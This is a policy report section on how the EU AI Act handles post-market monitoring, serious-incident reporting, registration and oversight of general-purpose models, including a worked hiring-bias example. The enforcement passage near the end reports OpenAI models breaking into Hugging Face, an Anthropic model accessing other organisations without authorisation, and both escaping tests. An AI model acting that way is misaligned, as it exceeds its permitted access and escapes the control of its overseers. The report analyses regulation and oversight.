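Single cases seem to prompt governments to act more than trends do. Australia planned its regulator, which will require companies to report incidents quickly, after the break-in at the health department's website, which ministers could learn about without an international database. The monitor would be more useful for problems that look minor in any one country. To find more of them, the OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the news reports it collects.

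## The European Union: both kinds of monitoring in one law

The European Union can require incident reports, which the OECD can only encourage governments to collect. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires providers and national authorities to monitor individual high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission must regularly review whether the law still suits the technology. Reports of serious incidents with individual systems must reach the Commission, so in principle it can recognise a fault that has appeared in several countries.

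### What applies in December 2026

The act's heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or scoring credit. Others are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. The duties for the first group were due to begin in August 2026, and those for the second a year later.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

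The articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports probably bind nobody in practice yet. The Omnibus did not postpone them, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and it did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

| Part of the law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | Began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. |
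| Bans on certain practices, such as manipulating vulnerable people | In force since February 2025, with a ban on "nudification" apps added on 2 December 2026 |
| Monitoring, incident reports and registration for listed high-risk uses | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring and incident reports for AI in regulated products | In practice from 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before those dates will be exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling that version without a monitoring plan. Most AI products change often, which should limit the problem, but the rule gives providers a reason to put off a redesign. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

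### How a provider watches its own system

The European Commission's *Article 72*, which shows the amended text, requires a provider to base its post-market monitoring on a written plan and continue the monitoring throughout the system's lifetime. The monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems.

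The article does not specify what to measure or how often, and the provider doesn't have to publish the results. The original law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. This is easier for companies, but two providers of hiring tools may now measure different things, in which case an authority could not compare or add up their results.

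Some of the data has to come from deployers. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool must follow the instructions, watch how the tool works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell the provider about relevant problems. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. But Article 72 mentions only data that deployers "may" provide, so a provider will probably need contracts with its customers to get regular figures. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data.

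### Two, ten or fifteen days

The act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it to the authority of the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets three deadlines, which run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

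- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means illegal harm to people in several EU countries
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

These are outer limits, and the provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

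The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. This notification is the act's main link between the two levels of monitoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities find "potentially harmful patterns". The law required this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published the draft that September and seems not to have issued a final version.

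For medical devices, the act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries. If the tumour-detection tool missed a patient's tumour, the report would go through the medical device system. If it missed tumours more often in one ethnic group, the provider might also have to file a report under the AI Act. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the act's direct scope and required the Commission to add equivalent monitoring and reporting duties to machinery law by August 2028. Anyone counting AI incidents in Europe will therefore have to combine several sets of reports.

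National authorities also carry out market surveillance. They can demand a provider's documents and training data, and its source code if other checks are not enough. They can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it or warn the people who use it. Once a year they must tell the Commission about any banned practices they have found. They must also pass on anything that might interest competition authorities, so an inspection of one product could contribute to an inquiry into the industry.

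### What the EU database will and won't show

Before selling a system for one of the listed high-risk uses, a provider must register it in a database that the Commission maintains. The entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and the countries where it is available. Public bodies must also register the systems they use. The public will be able to search most of the database, but police, migration and border systems go into a closed section, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

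Private deployers don't have to register, so a jobseeker in Spain could learn from the database that a hiring tool is on sale there, but not which Spanish companies use it. Entries don't include the number of users, so nobody could use them to calculate a rate from incident reports. They also don't have to name the general-purpose model a system is built on, whereas applications registered in China must display their model's filing number.

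A provider can decide that a system meant for a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task, but it must still register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but Parliament and the national governments restored it in May 2026, according to iason's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Simplify and Streamline Artificial Intelligence Rules*. The final text did shorten the entry, so providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system.

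The legislators argued that registration remains "crucial" for public accountability but should take a proportionate form for systems that are not high-risk. Authorities can still ask for the provider's full assessment, but outsiders cannot, and they would have needed the summary to spot a dubious exemption. Listing the countries would have shown an authority which exempted systems were on sale in its territory.

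### Watching general-purpose models

The developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Some of these duties don't apply to open-source models. Much stricter duties apply if the model has "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation used 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is just below California's threshold but almost ten times the European one.

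The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The cluster of 25,000 H100 chips described earlier would pass 10^25 in less than 12 days, which is shorter than the notice period. But companies plan their computing power well ahead, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. This is close to the advance warning of large training runs that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted in Britain.

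Compute is an increasingly weak guide to what a model can do, but the Commission can change the compute threshold, accept a developer's argument that a model above it is not dangerous, or designate a model below it as having systemic risk. It must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, which would give outsiders a basic record of the frontier.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to:

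- send the AI Office a report on each such model before release, and update it at least every six months for their most capable models
- monitor models after release and give independent evaluators access
- report incidents within the deadlines that apply to high-risk systems, or within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do. The reports cover several developers every six months, so they could become a valuable series for landscape monitoring, but they go to the AI Office and not to the public.

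### From a question to a recall

America's CAISI and Britain's AISI test closed models only when the developers agree, but the AI Office can require developers to give it access. It would normally start by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

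A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it should count as having systemic risk, it can send a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. An alert is harder to ignore than an ordinary complaint because the experts have an official role and must set out the facts.

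The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for many AI systems, as opposed to models. These include systems whose provider and model developer belong to the same corporate group, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for most systems that police forces and banks provide.

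The AI Office will receive incident reports for the high-risk systems it supervises and forward them to the authority in the provider's home country. It can inspect a company's premises, order the company to explain its system, and impose daily penalties if the company refuses. It must publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies, so the public will learn more from a European case than from most confidential reports that developers send to governments.

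### Reviews of the whole field

Every year the Commission must check whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether to add whole new areas to the high-risk list and on how well supervision works. A broader review, due by August 2029, must cover the money and staff of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, and whether the EU needs a separate AI agency.

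These are reviews of a law, and the act does not require the Commission to publish any fixed set of figures about AI. But the Commission needs evidence of what people have begun to use AI for when it makes its yearly decision on high-risk uses. Its Joint Research Centre provides some of this evidence. Through its AI Watch project, the centre mapped the companies, universities and public bodies active in AI by collecting patents, research papers and business records. In 2025 it published a wide-ranging report on generative AI. Such maps show where research and investment are growing, but they can miss widespread uses that produce no patents or papers, such as a hiring tool adopted by thousands of offices.

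Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, tracks AI use. It found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Like the American Census figure, this is only a rough measure of exposure. The AI Act does not require either body to produce these series, or anyone to match them with the incident reports.

### One fault, followed up and back

Suppose that in early 2028, after the rules for hiring have begun to apply, a company launches a tool for ranking job applications. It built the tool on another developer's general-purpose model. The model gives lower scores to people with a gap in their work history, many of them women who took maternity leave.

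One Spanish retailer might never notice. Say the tool shortlists 25% of applicants without a gap, but only 20 of the retailer's 100 equally qualified applicants with one. If the tool treated both groups alike, the number it shortlisted would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

SD = √(np(1 − p))

- n is the number of applicants with a gap, here 100.
- p is the shortlisting rate for the others, here 0.25.

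The retailer would expect 25 people on the shortlist, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and would see 20 or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. If the provider pooled the records of 16 such customers, it might find that the tool had shortlisted 320 of 1,600 people instead of the expected 400. The standard deviation would then be 17.3, so the shortfall of 80 would be 4.6 standard deviations, which chance would produce only a few times in a million. The provider is therefore much better placed to find the fault than its customers are, if they share their records.

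If the provider finds it, the case could go like this:

| Step | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|
| The provider analyses data on how its tool performs | Yes, but not this particular comparison |
| It reports the discrimination to Spain's authority within 15 days, and investigates | Yes |
| The authority acts within seven days and informs the Commission and the bodies that protect fundamental rights | Yes |
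| The authority asks the AI Office for information about the model that it could not get itself | No, but if it asks, the office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days |
| The scientific panel sends an alert | No |
| The AI Office questions the developer or tests the model | No |
| The AI Office asks the developer to correct the model | No, but the developer risks a fine if it refuses |
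| The AI Office warns other companies that use the model | No |
| Those companies correct their own tools and tell their customers | Yes, once they have reason to think their tools break the rules |

Information has to reach the Commission, but almost everything after that is optional. If the provider, the authority and the AI Office each took all the time they are allowed, Spain could wait 52 days for the information about the model. The law sets no deadline for what the AI Office does next.

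The weakest point is tracing the fault to the model. The provider may see only that its tool is biased. The Omnibus helps the provider somewhat, because the provider and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and either can now be fined for failing to do so. The provider can also complain to the AI Office about the developer. But if Polish and Dutch companies also sell tools built on the same model under different names, the Commission could receive three reports of discrimination from three countries, and the database entries would not have to show that the tools share a model.

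The AI Office might also lack grounds to act. It can require a developer to reduce a risk only if its tests raise serious concern about a systemic risk, and biased hiring scores may not qualify unless they affect a great many people. If a model is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, its developer has no duty to reduce systemic risks. The office could then check the developer's documentation, but the Spanish, Polish and Dutch authorities would have to deal with the tools one by one.

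If the model's developer had sold the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would handle the whole case. The developer would report to the office directly, so one body would see both the tool and the model. A Spanish authority that suspected a breach could only ask the office to look into it, and might wait up to four months for an answer.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog. The news site Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the public announcement or if officials kept the notification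 confidential.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor how their models are used after release.

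Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that not every developer had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. Companies must answer, but those that don't can be fined only after a second request. The questions about monitoring show how the office can learn about the field from companies' own arrangements. If the office asked every leading developer the same questions each year and published a summary of the answers, it would be doing landscape monitoring.

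In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiry to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to other organisations. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story. The inquiry probably consists of the August requests, since Virkkunen described them in nearly the same terms. None of these accounts mentions an alert from the scientific panel, a test of a model by the AI Office, or a fine.

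Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such cases. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models had escaped from tests. Its definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems and their effects, which fits a faulty product better than a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

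A second case soon showed the same uncertainty. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with the company. Euractiv noted that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Until the Commission or a court clarifies that threshold, the number of reports will partly depend on how cautiously each company's lawyers read the law.

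### Too many authorities and too few staff

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to Yicai. The invented hiring case would stall at its second step in a country with no working authority. The delay to December 2027 gives the other states time to catch up, and is a reasonable response to the complaint that companies would have faced rules nobody was ready to explain. It also means more than a year without compulsory reports on hiring tools and other systems already in use.

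Critics also worry about the number of bodies involved. A company may have to deal with a national AI authority, a data protection regulator, a financial or medical regulator and the AI Office. The Omnibus clarifies which cases the AI Office handles and requires the authorities to cooperate, but its exceptions create new divisions of responsibility. For example, a model developer's hiring assistant falls to the AI Office, while the same developer's system for controlling a power grid falls to a national authority. This keeps sector experts in charge of the products they know, but it also means that no single authority directly receives all the incident reports about one developer.

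The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size would have roughly three to eight models per person by the end of 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's projections for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers do most of the testing themselves, and the office can hire outside experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser. The Omnibus also lets the office recover the cost of cases in which an AI system broke the rules. The new law promises the office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

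Staff shortages matter more in Europe than they would under a purely voluntary scheme, because many of the steps that link monitoring of individual systems to monitoring of the wider field happen only if someone at the AI Office chooses to act. The office has opened channels for reports from whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models. These submissions could reveal faults that developers leave out of their own reports, but someone has to read them and notice when two complaints concern the same model.

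Companies object to the paperwork, particularly where they already report under other laws. The Omnibus lets small firms file simpler documents and requires the Commission to relax duties that product law already covers to the same standard. Makers of medical devices can add the AI Act's monitoring to their existing plans. These changes avoid real duplication. If all providers also reported the same few measures, such as the number of decisions a system made and the errors its users found, authorities could compare providers with little added paperwork. The Commission could still include a common set of measures in the voluntary template it has to publish by September 2027.
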